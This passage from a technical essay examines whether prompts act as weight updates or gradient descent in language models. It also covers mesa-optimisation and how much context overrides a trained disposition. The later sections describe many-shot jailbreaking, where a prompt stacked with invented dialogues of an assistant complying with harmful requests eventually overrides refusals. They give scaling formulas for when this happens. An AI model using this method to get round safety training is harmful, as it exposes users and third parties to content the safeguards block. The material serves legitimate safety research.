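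The second patch can't be applied to Gemma and Llama, two current families of open language models, because they have no biases. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2026) found substitutes in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*. Gemma's MLP applies two matrices to its input, and each gets a rank-one patch of the form above. Gemma then rescales the MLP's output to a standard length and multiplies each entry by a trained number. Changing these numbers can replace the bias patch. Each number changes by the context's effect on its entry, divided by the rescaled value of that entry.

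This works only if none of the rescaled entries is zero, and it is fragile when one is close to zero. If an entry is 0.001 and the context's effect on it is 1, the trained number has to change by 1,000. Llama and Falcon don't have this problem because they end the MLP with an ordinary matrix, which can take another rank-one patch. The equivalence would fail for a model that rescaled the output and then multiplied it by fixed numbers, because its MLP could not produce a large enough change. Goldwaser and colleagues know of no real model built that way.

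The researchers tested the patches on Gemma 3, with 1 billion weights, using prompts such as a request for a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars from a slightly annoyed robot. The original model received the prompt. The patched model received no context, and before each new token the researchers recomputed its weights to absorb the prompt and everything written so far. Whenever the two models produced different tokens, the patched one continued from the original's token, so that one error could not lead to others. With 32-bit numbers, the tokens matched every time. With bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in practice, 87.5 percent matched. A more stable version of the method, which puts most of the change into a weight matrix and leaves only a remainder for the trained numbers, brought this back to 100 percent. Falcon-7B matched at every token in both formats without the more stable version.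 The method also worked on a larger Gemma 3 model when the context included an image.

### An identity true of every model

Dherin and colleagues say the patch belongs to a computation that is "never performed on the hardware". The patch exists for any prompt, including one that contains no examples and sets no task, and for any weights, including the random ones a network has before training. An untrained network can't translate French however many examples it reads, yet the effect of those examples on each of its MLPs is an exact rank-one patch. The patch doesn't depend on attention either, because a recurrent network also has one.

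The result is so general because the three-line proof requires only that $a$ is not zero, while $a_C$ can be any vector. Innocenti and Achour's version therefore includes some odd cases, such as a patch that makes the last token in a sequence, taken alone, give the output of an earlier token, which we would not call learning.

We can't predict from the formula alone which prompts will override training, because it holds whether or not they do. Suppose two models read the same long prompt followed by the same harmful request, and one refuses while the other complies. Each has an exact patch, but computing it requires $a_C$, and we can only get $a_C$ by running the prompt, at which point we could simply read the answer.

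Writing a prompt's effect as a weight change also doesn't settle where in the model the prompt acts. Goldwaser and colleagues note that infinitely many sets of weight changes would produce the same output. They spread theirs over all the layers, partly to keep each change small. Putting the whole effect into the last layer caused problems with rounding errors, but using a few late layers worked with little loss of accuracy. The question of which layer a persuasive prompt has rewritten therefore has no answer until someone chooses a convention for placing the changes. They also state that being able to express a context as a weight change does not imply that the transformer carries out such a procedure.

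The existence of a patch is uninformative, then, but its properties might not be. Dherin and colleagues compared the patch with fine-tuning, which bears on whether models learn from context by gradient descent. They also measured how much the patch changed with each further example in a linear regression prompt. The changes shrank smoothly towards zero with attention but stayed erratic when a recurrent network replaced it, which may help explain why recurrent networks are worse at in-context learning.

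A researcher could have made even this finding from the activations alone, without describing the prompt's effect as a change in weights. If $a_i$ is the attention output after $i$ examples, the next example changes the patch by $\lVert W(a_{i+1}-a_i)\rVert/\lVert a\rVert$. For a given query, $W$ and $a$ are fixed, so the patch converges exactly when the activation $Wa_i$ does.

### One patch for many queries

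The best reply to the objection is to accept an approximation. Researchers fit a single static patch, rather than a new one for every token, to approximate the prompt's effect on many queries. They then add the patch to the weights and remove the prompt. Dherin and colleagues call this static patch a "thought patch". No theorem guarantees that it will work on queries that weren't used to fit it, so this version of the account can fail. Where it succeeds, the prompt acts like a single change to the model, whose size and direction we can measure.

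Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, fit both a vector and a matrix. They run the model on a set of inputs with the instruction and without it, and record the context vector $\delta_i$ and the no-context attention output $a_i$ for each token. The vector that best fits all the $\delta_i$ in the least-squares sense is their average. Adding an average of this kind to a model's activations is an established way to steer it, and the derivation gives a reason for the practice. The best-fitting matrix is

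$$M = \Big(\sum_i W\delta_i a_i^{\top}\Big)\Big(\sum_i a_i a_i^{\top}\Big)^{-1},$$

which adds up the write for each token and then corrects for the overlap between them.

The two-dimensional case shows what this loses. Suppose that the context adds $(0,1)$ to the attention outputs of three tokens, $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. A fixed vector reproduces the effect exactly, but no fixed matrix can. The formula gives

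$$M = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0.88&0.84\end{pmatrix},$$

which shifts the three tokens by 0.88, 0.84 and 1.2 where the context shifts each by 1. If the context moved different tokens in different directions, the vector would do badly and the matrix might do better.

The inverse in the formula exists only if the recorded $a_i$ span the whole space. With fewer tokens than dimensions, many matrices fit equally well, and the data don't determine how the patch will act on unfamiliar inputs. A patch can therefore fit a few examples perfectly and still fail on a new wording.

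Dherin and colleagues ran the first test of a static patch, fitting it to a one-layer transformer on linear regression using between 1 and 100 queries. With few queries, the patch worked much better on those queries than on new ones. As the number of queries grew, the gap narrowed and the patched model's predictions approached those of the prompted model.

Mazzawi and colleagues tested patches on a real language model, Gemma 3 1B. When the instruction was to add or multiply three single-digit numbers, a patch built from ten examples matched the prompt at 100 percent on new numbers. When the task was to translate single words into English, scored by closeness of meaning, the patch scored 92.7 against the prompt's 97.4 for French, and 95.0 against 98.4 for Spanish. When the task was to name a country's capital, the model was 79 percent accurate with the prompt and 47.6 percent accurate with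 the patch.

They also tried to write new information into the weights, in the form of small invented dictionaries. With 32 entries, the patched model answered 91 percent of queries correctly, while the original model with the dictionary in its prompt answered all of them correctly. When the researchers reworded the queries, the patched model's accuracy fell to 42.7 percent. Rewording lowered accuracy to 83.3 percent even with only four entries, so the dictionary's size was not the only cause. A prompt can work for many wordings of a query, but this patch reproduced its effect for only some of them.

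Skianis and Likas had less success with the method. They built a fixed rank-one patch from the formula of Dherin and colleagues and tested it in Qwen2.5-0.5B on six word and number tasks, choosing the best layer and strength on separate data. The patch averaged 13 percent, against 89 percent for sixteen examples in the prompt. A rank-one change trained by gradient descent averaged 88 percent, so a rank-one change can handle these tasks, but the formula didn't produce the right one. Even the trained change fell to 48 percent when they reworded the test as a question and answer.

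The patches did worst on different tasks in the two studies. The patches on Gemma did well on arithmetic and French and worst on capitals. The patch on Qwen did best on capitals, at 59 percent, and scored zero on French and both arithmetic tasks. The studies differed in model, fitting method and direction of translation, so neither is enough to conclude that some kinds of prompt are easier to turn into weight changes than others.

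Woo, Shin and Hwang (2026), in *Learn the Effects, Not the Examples*, tested thought patches on 12 classification tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a review or sorting news by topic. They also introduced their own static patch, which changes the matrix that combines the attention heads' outputs rather than changing the MLP, and fitted it on 25 queries for each possible answer. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

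| Model | No examples | Examples in the prompt | Thought patch | Attention patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 61.0 | 68.5 | 56.2 | 70.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.5 | 78.6 | 70.8 | 80.7 |
| Gemma-2-27b | 82.2 | 87.9 | 84.7 | 87.3 |

On the two smaller models, the thought patch did worse than no examples. It cut Llama's accuracy on school science questions from 87.0 to 45.7 percent, although examples in the prompt had barely changed the score. The attention patch came close to or beat the prompt on all three models. On Llama, it also worked when the model had to write whole answers, raising accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems from 51 to about 70 percent, the same as examples in the prompt.

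Woo and colleagues then tested the two parts of the attention patch separately. On Llama, the fixed vector alone scored 72.8 percent, slightly below the model with no examples, while the matrix alone scored 80.6 percent, almost as much as both together. The examples' effect on a token therefore depended heavily on the token, though one fixed matrix described that dependence well enough for these tasks. They also found that the patch's size and the number of directions it acted in varied from layer to layer, in different ways for different models, and that the largest changes were not always those with the most directions. These results show that a static patch can be measured. So far, though, patches have only been measured after the fact, and nobody has shown that the measurements can be used to predict behaviour.

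Outperforming the prompt is also a mixed result if the patch is meant to describe what the prompt does. On a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, the examples in the prompt lowered Llama's accuracy from 66.9 to 50.7 percent, while the attention patch gave 68.7 percent. Much the same happened with Qwen. Across tasks, the patch's gains tracked the prompt's gains closely, with correlations between 0.85 and 0.998 depending on the model, but in these cases the patch did not reproduce the harm. That is useful for improving performance, but studying when a context makes a model behave worse requires a patch that reproduces the harm as well.

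Long contexts may be harder to replace with a weight change. *PatchKV* (2026) fits a static MLP patch over many reference queries, but it keeps a compressed store of keys and values and uses the patch to make up for what the compression lost.

A useful test for goal stability would fit a patch on some requests and use it to predict which other requests the model will answer under the same prompt, before anyone runs them. An explanation of jailbreaks in terms of the patch has to pass the same test. In the closest result so far, Mazzawi and colleagues asked Gemma to rewrite offensive sentences politely. The originals scored 90.5 percent for toxicity. The rewrites scored 6.7 percent with the instruction in the prompt and 6.2 percent with a patch built from ten examples, though the patched model kept somewhat less of the meaning. But post-training already encourages polite rewriting, whereas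 a prompt that overrides a refusal has to work against the slow weights. The result is therefore weak evidence that a static patch could capture the effect of such a prompt.

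## Does a model learn from its context by gradient descent?

Every prompt has an exact weight patch, so a context always acts like some change to the model's weights. A much stronger claim is that the context acts like the change that training on the same examples would make. If that were true, a prompt full of harmful examples should have roughly the same effect as fine-tuning on them, and findings about how fine-tuning erodes safeguards would also apply to prompts.

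The answer depends on what the gradient descent is supposed to act on. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) points out that different papers mean different things by the claim. Some mean that a transformer fits a small model, such as a linear function, which exists only in its activations. The evidence for this is good, but it comes from toy networks. Others mean that the context changes the network's behaviour as a gradient step on the network's own weights would. The evidence on this in language models is mostly negative.

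### One attention layer, one gradient step

In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023) showed how a single linear attention layer can carry out a gradient step. The prompt lists $N$ examples, each with an input $x_i$ and an output $y_i$, and asks for the output at a new input $x$. A linear model $W$ predicts $Wx_i$ for each example, and its loss is the average squared error,

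$$L(W)=\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert Wx_i-y_i\rVert^2.$$

One gradient step of size $\eta$ changes the model by

$$\Delta W=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(y_i-Wx_i)\,x_i^{\top}.$$

This is a sum of outer products, like the contents of a fast-weight memory, with each input as the key and the error on that input as the value. An attention layer can therefore compute it. The key and query matrices pick out the input part of each token, and the value matrix computes the error. For the new input, the layer returns

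$$\Delta W\,x=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(y_i-Wx_i)\,(x_i\cdot x),$$

which is exactly how much one gradient step would change the prediction. If $W$ starts at zero, the error is just $y_i$, and the layer stores each output under its input, as the plain additive rule does.

Suppose the hidden function is $2a-b$ for an input $(a,b)$, and the prompt gives its value at $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. If $W$ starts at zero and $\eta/N=1$, one step of gradient descent gives $W=(2,-1)$, which is correct. If the second example is at $(0.6,0.8)$ instead, where the function equals 0.4, the two inputs are not orthogonal and one step gives $W=(2.24, 0.32)$. The prediction at $(3,1)$ is then 7.04, but the correct answer is 5. The next three steps give predictions of 3.2, 5.73 and 4.35, and later steps continue to approach 5.

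A transformer can take more gradient descent steps by using more layers. Each layer subtracts from the stored outputs what its step accounted for, so the next layer works on the remaining error. The construction changes the data as it passes through the network, without storing $W$ explicitly.

A construction shows only that suitable weights exist. To test whether training produces them, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on random regression tasks with ten-dimensional inputs, each with a new hidden function. The trained layer's loss matched that of one gradient step with the best step size. After a correction for scale, its weights matched the construction, and averaging the two sets of weights left the loss unchanged. When the inputs were larger than any in training, the layer and the gradient step got worse in the same way. Matching errors are stronger evidence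 of a shared method than matching successes, because different methods are less likely to share mistakes than correct answers.

However, the layer's architecture may have allowed little else. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that a single layer of linear attention can do no better than one gradient step. Deeper networks were less constrained, and they generally beat the same number of plain gradient steps. They closely matched a variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs at each step. Networks with softmax also resembled the construction, though less closely.

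In most of these experiments, each token already contained both an input and its output. When the researchers put them in separate tokens, a two-layer network with softmax in its first layer learned to copy each pair into one token. It then matched one gradient step rather than two. The researchers limit their findings to small transformers and simple regression problems.

### From toy networks to language models

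*Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2022) claimed that real language models learn from their context by gradient descent. With the softmax removed from attention, the examples in the prompt add a sum of outer products to a matrix, and a gradient update to a linear layer has the same form. But in a gradient update, one vector in each product is an error signal computed from a loss. The corresponding vector in attention is a value, and the algebra doesn't show that it acts as an error signal, so the case for the claim rests on the paper's experiments.

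In one experiment, two GPT-style models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights, were given up to 32 examples of each of six classification tasks. The examples were either put in the prompt or used to fine-tune the model, with one pass in the same order and changes only to the key and value matrices. Of the test items that fine-tuning corrected, the prompt also corrected 86 percent on average in the smaller model and 89 percent in the larger. The prompt and fine-tuning also changed the attention outputs in somewhat similar directions. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, averaged 0.19 and 0.23 in the two models, compared with about zero for random changes. A cosine of 0.2 still means an angle of nearly 80 degrees.

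The accuracies of the smaller model, in percent, do not suggest that the two methods did the same thing.

| Task | No examples | Fine-tuning | Examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2, two labels | 70.5 | 73.9 | 92.7 |
| SST5, five labels | 39.3 | 39.5 | 45.0 |
| MR, two labels | 65.9 | 73.0 | 89.0 |
| Subj, two labels | 72.6 | 77.8 | 90.0 |
| AGNews, four labels | 46.3 | 65.3 | 79.2 |
| CB, three labels | 37.5 | 55.4 | 57.1 |

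On the first task, fine-tuning added about 3 points and the prompt added 22. A prompted model that gets so many items right will also get most of the items that fine-tuning corrected, even if the two methods have nothing else in common.

Deutch and colleagues found a flaw in the measure of internal similarity. Dai and colleagues had scaled each attention output to length 1 before taking differences. Let $z$ be the output without examples, and add to it two unrelated random vectors, $r$ and $r'$, each with a squared length of $3\lVert z\rVert^2$. In a space with many dimensions, the three vectors are nearly perpendicular, so $z+r$ and $z+r'$ both have length $2\lVert z\rVert$. After scaling, the first change is

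$$\frac{z+r}{2\lVert z\rVert}-\frac{z}{\lVert z\rVert}=\frac{r-z}{2\lVert z\rVert},$$

and the second is the same with $r'$. Both contain $-z$, so their cosine similarity is $1/4$ although the two vectors are pure noise. That is higher than either of the averages that Dai and colleagues reported. When Deutch and colleagues repeated the comparison on the 1.3-billion-weight model without the scaling, the average fell from 0.187 to 0.102.

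They then ran the test on networks with random weights, which cannot learn from context. On four of five tasks, the untrained network's attention outputs scored at least as high as the trained model's. On the first task, for example, the untrained network scored 0.09 and the trained model scored 0.05. On a second measure, which compares changes in where the model attends, the trained model scored clearly higher on two tasks (0.31 to 0.05 and 0.25 to 0.17), and the scores on the other three were close. The trained model may therefore have learned some resemblance to gradient descent, but most of the original evidence can be explained without it.

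In-context learning can also be expected to differ from ordinary fine-tuning because of how the layers affect one another. When a model reads a prompt, the change in each layer depends only on the layers before it. In ordinary fine-tuning, it also depends on the later layers, because the error signal passes backwards from the output. Deutch and colleagues tried a version of gradient descent in which a layer's update doesn't depend on later layers. It turns each layer's output directly into a prediction of the next word and updates that layer using only the error in that prediction. This raised the average similarity of attention outputs from 0.102 to 0.167, and of changes in attention from 0.267 to 0.336. The scores are still low, but the increase suggests that any learning rule inside a language model would have to work layer by layer.

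### What the order of examples shows

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argued against generalising from toy networks to language models. The toy networks were trained specifically to learn from input-output pairs, while language models are trained on ordinary text. The existence of weights that can simulate gradient descent on one task also does not show that ordinary pre-training produces weights that do so on every task.

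One of their stronger objections is that the construction's scaling factor is $\eta/N$, so a network would need to know how many examples the prompt contains, and the construction doesn't explain how it would. They also calculate that, under the construction, more than 99.99 percent of the entries in the key and query matrices should be zero, which is far from true of LLaMA-7B. This is a weak test because only certain products of the matrices have to match the construction, and a model that represents inputs and outputs along different axes could do the same computation without any zeros.

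Their argument from order is better. Gradient descent on a whole batch averages the gradients of all the examples, so their order makes no difference, but language models are sensitive to order. Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B eight news-classification examples in ten different orders, and its output probabilities varied more than they did after fine-tuning, even when the fine-tuning used versions of gradient descent in which order matters. The result rules out an exact match between in-context learning and batch gradient descent, but not a looser resemblance to some order-dependent rule.

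They also compared the ten most likely next words under each method. Two prompts with the same examples in a different order agreed with each other more than a prompt agreed with fine-tuning. But most pairs of models fine-tuned with different step sizes or for different lengths of time also agreed poorly with each other. The low agreement between prompts and fine-tuning is therefore only weak evidence about whether prompts work by gradient descent.

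The account in terms of weight patches doesn't settle the matter either. In *Learning without training*, Dherin and colleagues write the patches for successively longer contexts as steps of gradient descent, and then explain why this form alone means little. Take any sequence of weight changes, $W_{i+1}=W_i+G_i$, and define a loss for each step as

$$L_i(W)=-\frac{1}{h}\,\mathrm{trace}(G_i^{\top}W).$$

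The gradient of this loss is $-G_i/h$, so a gradient step of size $h$ adds exactly $G_i$. The loss is defined from the change it is supposed to explain, so a random walk would pass the same test. Saying that a model performs gradient descent is informative only if the loss is chosen in advance.

Dherin and colleagues therefore tested the patches against a loss they had not derived from the patches. In a transformer trained on linear regression, they compared the patch from a growing list of examples with the weight change from fine-tuning the MLP on the same examples. The two changes reduced test error in similar ways and pointed in closely aligned directions. This supports the stronger claim for a network trained on regression, but not for a language model trained on text.

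### Learning the same data both ways

Comparisons of accuracy on familiar tasks are hard to interpret, because a model may already know how to judge a film review and only need to find out that this is the task. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by using artificial languages, whose strings follow invented grammars that a model cannot have learned beforehand. They gave 1 to 1,024 strings to each of 18 open base models (0.5 to 13 billion weights), either in the prompt or as fine-tuning data. They then tested whether the model gave new valid strings a higher probability than strings with one error. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

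With enough strings, such as 512, every fine-tuned model scored above 0.99. Scores from prompting varied much more. With up to 32 strings, which fit in every model's context, model families averaged from 0.59 for Llama-3 to 0.78 for Qwen and Mistral. Given the same number of strings, fine-tuning did better than prompting in most models, and its lead grew with the number of strings. Prompting came close in three models, including Mistral-7B. On altered versions of the grammar, the two methods did equally well, and both succeeded only on the version closest to the original.

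The ranking is the reverse of what Dai and colleagues found, and differences in training may explain part of the disagreement. Dai and colleagues fine-tuned for a single pass, whereas Ghosh and colleagues trained for 50 and kept the best. In their main comparison, Shen and colleagues trained for 200 passes on eight examples or fewer, which risks overfitting. On news topics, their fine-tuned model got 42 percent right after training on eight examples and 69 percent after training on 512. But the results also fit a simpler pattern, in which prompts do best when the model already knows the task and fine-tuning does best when the task is new.

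Ghosh and colleagues also checked whether the same strings were easy for in-context learning and fine-tuning. The correlation between the two methods' losses was positive but below 0.8, and it tended to fall as the number of strings rose. If both methods were the same learning process, more data should not make their losses less correlated. The higher correlation with fewer strings may only reflect that both methods start from the same pre-trained weights. Replacing the symbols while keeping the grammar affected in-context learning more than fine-tuning, and in-context learning did worst with tokens that the model had rarely seen in pre-training.

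*When Thoughts Become Memory* compares the methods by how many bits each saves in encoding the right answers to new questions. One test used a three-layer transformer trained to learn regression tasks from context. When the model could read all the examples at once, prompting saved 2.7 to 7.0 more bits per query than fine-tuning. Every fine-tuning schedule the researchers tried had made the model worse on the tasks they used for tuning, so the best recipe was to leave the weights unchanged. Fine-tuning did better only when there were more examples than the model could read at once. With a limit of 16 examples, it was ahead from 256 examples onwards.

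"Learning by gradient descent" can mean fitting a small regression model inside the activations or updating the network's own weights, and this result separates the two. The network may well do the first, as other toy networks do. But gradient descent on its weights made its performance worse, while reading the same examples in context improved it. In GPT-2, an older language model, fine-tuning on four passages of Shakespeare that fit in its context predicted new passages better than putting the four in the prompt, by 0.35 to 0.55 bits per token. The effect of one method therefore doesn't reliably predict the effect of the other.

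### Do examples teach a task or identify it?

If the gradient-descent account is right, examples with random labels should teach the model nothing useful. In the construction, the update is the sum of each example's error multiplied by its input. Random labels have no relation to the inputs, so these terms tend to cancel and leave only noise.

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested whether language models need correct labels in their examples. They used 26 datasets, six models including GPT-3, and two ways of scoring the answers. When they replaced the correct labels in a set of 16 examples with random ones, accuracy fell by only 0 to 5 points, with an average of 2.6 on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. The models still did better than with no examples. Going beyond eight examples helped little, whether the labels were correct or random.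 In ordinary supervised training, adding examples usually helps a great deal when there are still so few.

Other parts of the examples mattered more. Replacing the input texts with unrelated sentences lowered performance by 3 to 16 points in most of the set-ups. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted a label from the text. The examples therefore seem to have worked largely by showing what kind of text to expect and which answers were possible. *When Thoughts Become Memory* calls this repairing the model's prior over outputs, which a context can do even when it contains no information about the particular question.

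Consistently reversed labels, unlike random ones, give the model a consistent alternative to what it already knows, and they produce a different result. In some experiments in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), every example of positive sentiment was labeled "negative" and the reverse, but answers were scored against the true labels. A model that learned the reversed rule would therefore score well below 50 percent, as large models did. Small models' scores dropped only slightly, so they had kept to the usual meanings. GPT-3 models fell to the level of guessing but not below it, even when every label was reversed. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), which also rotated the labels of a three-way task, likewise concludes that small models cannot reverse their labels.

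Examples can therefore both identify a task and teach a rule, and larger models are better at learning a rule that contradicts their training. The small models kept the usual label meanings because they could not learn the reversed ones. That stability is unreliable because it disappears as models improve. A reversed label is also a far milder conflict than a request the model was trained to refuse. This behavior does not require gradient descent, since a model could produce it by treating the examples as evidence about which rule applies, as the Bayesian account proposes.

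### An optimiser inside the model

If a network runs gradient descent on its context, training has produced a second optimiser inside the first. Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term mesa-optimisation for this in 2019. The outer optimiser, the training process, adjusts the slow weights. The inner one, the mesa-optimiser, arises in the trained model and works towards its own objective. They worried that this objective might differ from the one the developers trained for.

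von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, looked for such an optimiser in networks trained only to predict the next item in a sequence. This answers part of the objection that earlier toy networks had practised on labelled pairs. The sequences were still artificial. Each came from a random system in which the next state $s_{t+1}$ depended on the current one, $s_t$. The hypothesis was that the network fits a model $\Phi$ to the sequence so far by reducing

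$$L_t(\Phi)=\sum_{t'=1}^{t-1}\tfrac12\lVert s_{t'+1}-\Phi s_{t'}\rVert^2,$$

and then uses $\Phi$ to predict what comes next. The researchers describe $\Phi$ as an implicit kind of fast weight.

The theory predicts that early layers join neighbouring items, because each training pair for $\Phi$ consists of a state and its successor. In trained networks with seven softmax layers, a linear read-out could recover the previous item almost perfectly from the first layer's output at the current position. When the network saw only part of each state, and so needed a longer history, the read-out could recover several earlier items. The information needed for gradient descent is therefore available to later layers, but a read-out alone cannot show that they use it for that purpose.

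The researchers also designed an attention layer that finds the best $\Phi$ directly instead of taking one step towards it. A small network with one softmax layer and one of these new layers also learned to join neighbouring items. They conclude that the trained networks learn from a sequence with near-optimal efficiency, and that the same mechanism lets them learn new tasks from examples in the context.

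The context supplies the data that determine $\Phi$, but the objective is squared prediction error whatever the sequence contains. In the construction, the matrices that compute this error are slow weights, so no prompt can replace them. Fitting $\Phi$ to a new sequence therefore changes the network's prediction but not its goal, if "goal" is the right word for this objective.

Behaviour can still change a great deal. If a prompt shows an assistant complying with one harmful request after another, the best prediction from that prompt is that the assistant will comply again. A model that acts on this prediction has lost its trained disposition for the length of the conversation, although its inner objective has not changed. Jailbreaks can therefore succeed even when the inner objective is fixed, and a successful one is not evidence that the model has adopted a harmful aim.

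The two cases should lead to different behavior when the context changes again. A model that is only fitting its context should go back to refusing once later text makes refusal the better prediction, but a model that had taken on a new aim might keep pursuing it and look for ways around the new text. Regression tasks cannot show this difference because they involve no aim that could persist after the evidence for it is gone.

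## How much context does it take to override a trained disposition?

A model could predict from its context that the assistant will comply again without running anything like gradient descent. In the Bayesian account, the main rival to the fast-weight one, a model learns many kinds of text and speaker in pre-training, then infers from the prompt which of them it is continuing. Each example is evidence for one behaviour over another. Training sets the prior odds, meaning how strongly the model favours one behaviour before any evidence from the context. Researchers call the resulting probabilities the model's beliefs, without implying conviction, and usually estimate them from its outputs.

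Suppose a model favours refusing over complying by 400 to 1, and each example of compliance in its context is twice as probable from a compliant kind of assistant as from a refusing kind. By Bayes's rule, nine such examples should multiply the odds of complying by 512, which makes complying more likely than refusing. Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition, so evidence accumulates much as writes do in an additive fast-weight memory.

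### Does training change the starting point or the slope?

Anil, Durmus and colleagues measured what many examples do in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024). They filled a prompt with invented dialogues in which an assistant complied with requests that a model should refuse, and put a new request at the end. They then recorded the negative log-probability of a harmful answer, which falls as the answer becomes more likely. Averaged over many requests, it followed a power law in the number of dialogues, $n$:

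$$-\log P = C\,n^{-\alpha} + K.$$

Here $C$ sets how high the curve starts, $\alpha$ how fast it falls, and $K$ the level it approaches.

The attack failed on Claude 2.0 with five dialogues in the prompt but worked consistently with 256, on tasks from insulting the user to producing violent content. Claude 2.0, GPT-4 and three other models of that period gave malign answers to personality questions after about 128 examples. Results on harmless tasks such as trivia questions also followed power laws, which suggests that the attack uses the same mechanism as ordinary in-context learning. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reports the same kind of curve for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

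Training that lowered $\alpha$ to zero would stop further examples from helping the attacker, whereas training that only raised $C$ would increase the number of examples needed. Anil and colleagues tracked both numbers through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. $C$ rose, so a harmful answer to a single request became less likely, but $\alpha$ did not fall, so the model remained susceptible to attacks with more examples.

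The increase in the number of examples needed can still be large. With $K=0$, the number of examples that brings the negative log-probability down to a level $t$ is $(C/t)^{1/\alpha}$. Doubling $C$ therefore multiplies the number by $2^{1/\alpha}$, which is 4 when $\alpha=0.5$ and 16 when $\alpha=0.25$. If a model has a short context, the attack might need more examples than fit. But larger models in the Claude 2.0 family tended to have larger exponents, so they needed fewer examples.

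Anil and colleagues also trained models on attack prompts containing up to ten harmful dialogues, teaching them to answer harmlessly. In tests with up to 30 dialogues, $C$ had risen again and $\alpha$ was largely unchanged. Reinforcement learning on such prompts gave the same result. The slope fell to about zero only for harmless examples, which posed no danger. The model already gave harmless answers, so it had nothing more to learn from them.

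Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, tried to separate what training does to the prior from what it does to the model's knowledge of each behaviour. For two behaviours, their formula for the probability of the next example after $n$ examples is

$$p(n)=\frac{\rho_+P_+^{\,sn+1}+\rho_-P_-^{\,sn+1}}{\rho_+P_+^{\,sn}+\rho_-P_-^{\,sn}}.$$

The prior probabilities of the two behaviours are $\rho_+$ and $\rho_-$, the probabilities of an example under each behaviour are $P_+$ and $P_-$, and $s$ is how much one example counts. When Arora and colleagues fitted the formula to the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, the tuned version had lower priors for harmful replies and for three undesirable personas. With enough examples, however, the probability of the unwanted behaviour approached its maximum in both versions.

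The same researchers found that, in small networks, training can change more than the prior. They trained networks on text from five random processes, then fine-tuned them on one. A little fine-tuning strongly shifted the prior without affecting knowledge of the other processes, but more fine-tuning suppressed that knowledge too. Direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse outputs, affected the networks' knowledge of all five processes. Larger networks needed more fine-tuning before the prior moved. The finding that training shifts only the prior therefore applies to the methods and amounts of training that researchers have tried, and a different kind of training might do more.

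### A formula for the transition point

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, used the Bayesian account to predict when a model will switch. They combined examples in the prompt with activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's activations while it runs. To find the vector, they recorded activations for answers that fit a chosen character and for answers that don't, and took the difference between the two averages. Steering changes neither the prompt nor the slow weights. Their formula for the odds of the new behaviour against the trained one is

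$$\log(\text{odds}) = a m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}.$$

The constant $b$ is the logarithm of the prior odds, which is negative when training favours the old behaviour. $N$ is the number of examples, and $\gamma$ is how much evidence the first one supplies. $m$ is the multiple of the steering vector, and $a$ converts $m$ into log odds.

For an ideal observer, every example would contradict the trained behaviour equally, so the evidence would grow in proportion to the number of examples, $N$. Because the observed curves follow power laws, Bigelow and colleagues multiply the evidence by a discount of $N^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The discounted evidence grows as $N^{1-\alpha}$, so it keeps increasing, but more and more slowly.

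The steering term follows from assuming that a model represents a concept along a straight line in its activations, and that the concept's probability is a logistic function of position on that line. Moving a fixed distance along the line then adds a fixed amount to the log odds. Bigelow and colleagues interpret this as a change to the prior because the amount is the same for every prompt.

The two behaviours are equally likely when the log odds are zero. Solving for $N$ gives the transition point,

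$$N^{*} = \left[-\frac{a m + b}{\gamma}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

With $b=-6$, $\gamma=1$ and $\alpha=0.5$, the prior odds are about 400 to 1 against the new behaviour, and the evidence grows as the square root of the number of examples. Without steering, $N^{*}=6^2=36$. A steering term of $-2$, which pushes the model towards its trained behaviour, raises this to $8^2=64$, and a term of $+2$ lowers it to $4^2=16$. The table gives the probability of the new behaviour in percent.

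| Examples | Steering −2 | No steering | Steering +2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 11.9 | 50 |
| 36 | 11.9 | 50 | 88.1 |
| 64 | 50 | 88.1 | 98.2 |
| 100 | 88.1 | 98.2 | 99.8 |

Without steering, the first 16 examples raise the probability by 12 points and the next 48 raise it by 76. A tester who stopped at 16 might conclude that the model was resistant. Testing with no examples wouldn't distinguish this model from one with the same $b$ but $\gamma=2$. Both would show the new behaviour 0.2 percent of the time, but the second would switch after 9 examples instead of 36. We therefore can't infer how much context a model can withstand from how rarely it misbehaves on single requests.

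Doubling the strength of the disposition to $b=-12$ quadruples the transition point to 144 examples. But since $N^{1-\alpha}$ has no upper limit, enough examples can override any finite $b$. The same is true under the additive memory rule.

The formula also doesn't quite match the power law that inspired its discount. In the unsteered case, going from 9 to 36 examples divides the negative log-probability by 4.4, and going from 36 to 144 divides it by about 280. Under a power law with $K=0$, both fourfold increases would divide it by the same factor. The two curves can look similar over a limited range but give very different forecasts for long contexts.

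### How well did it predict?

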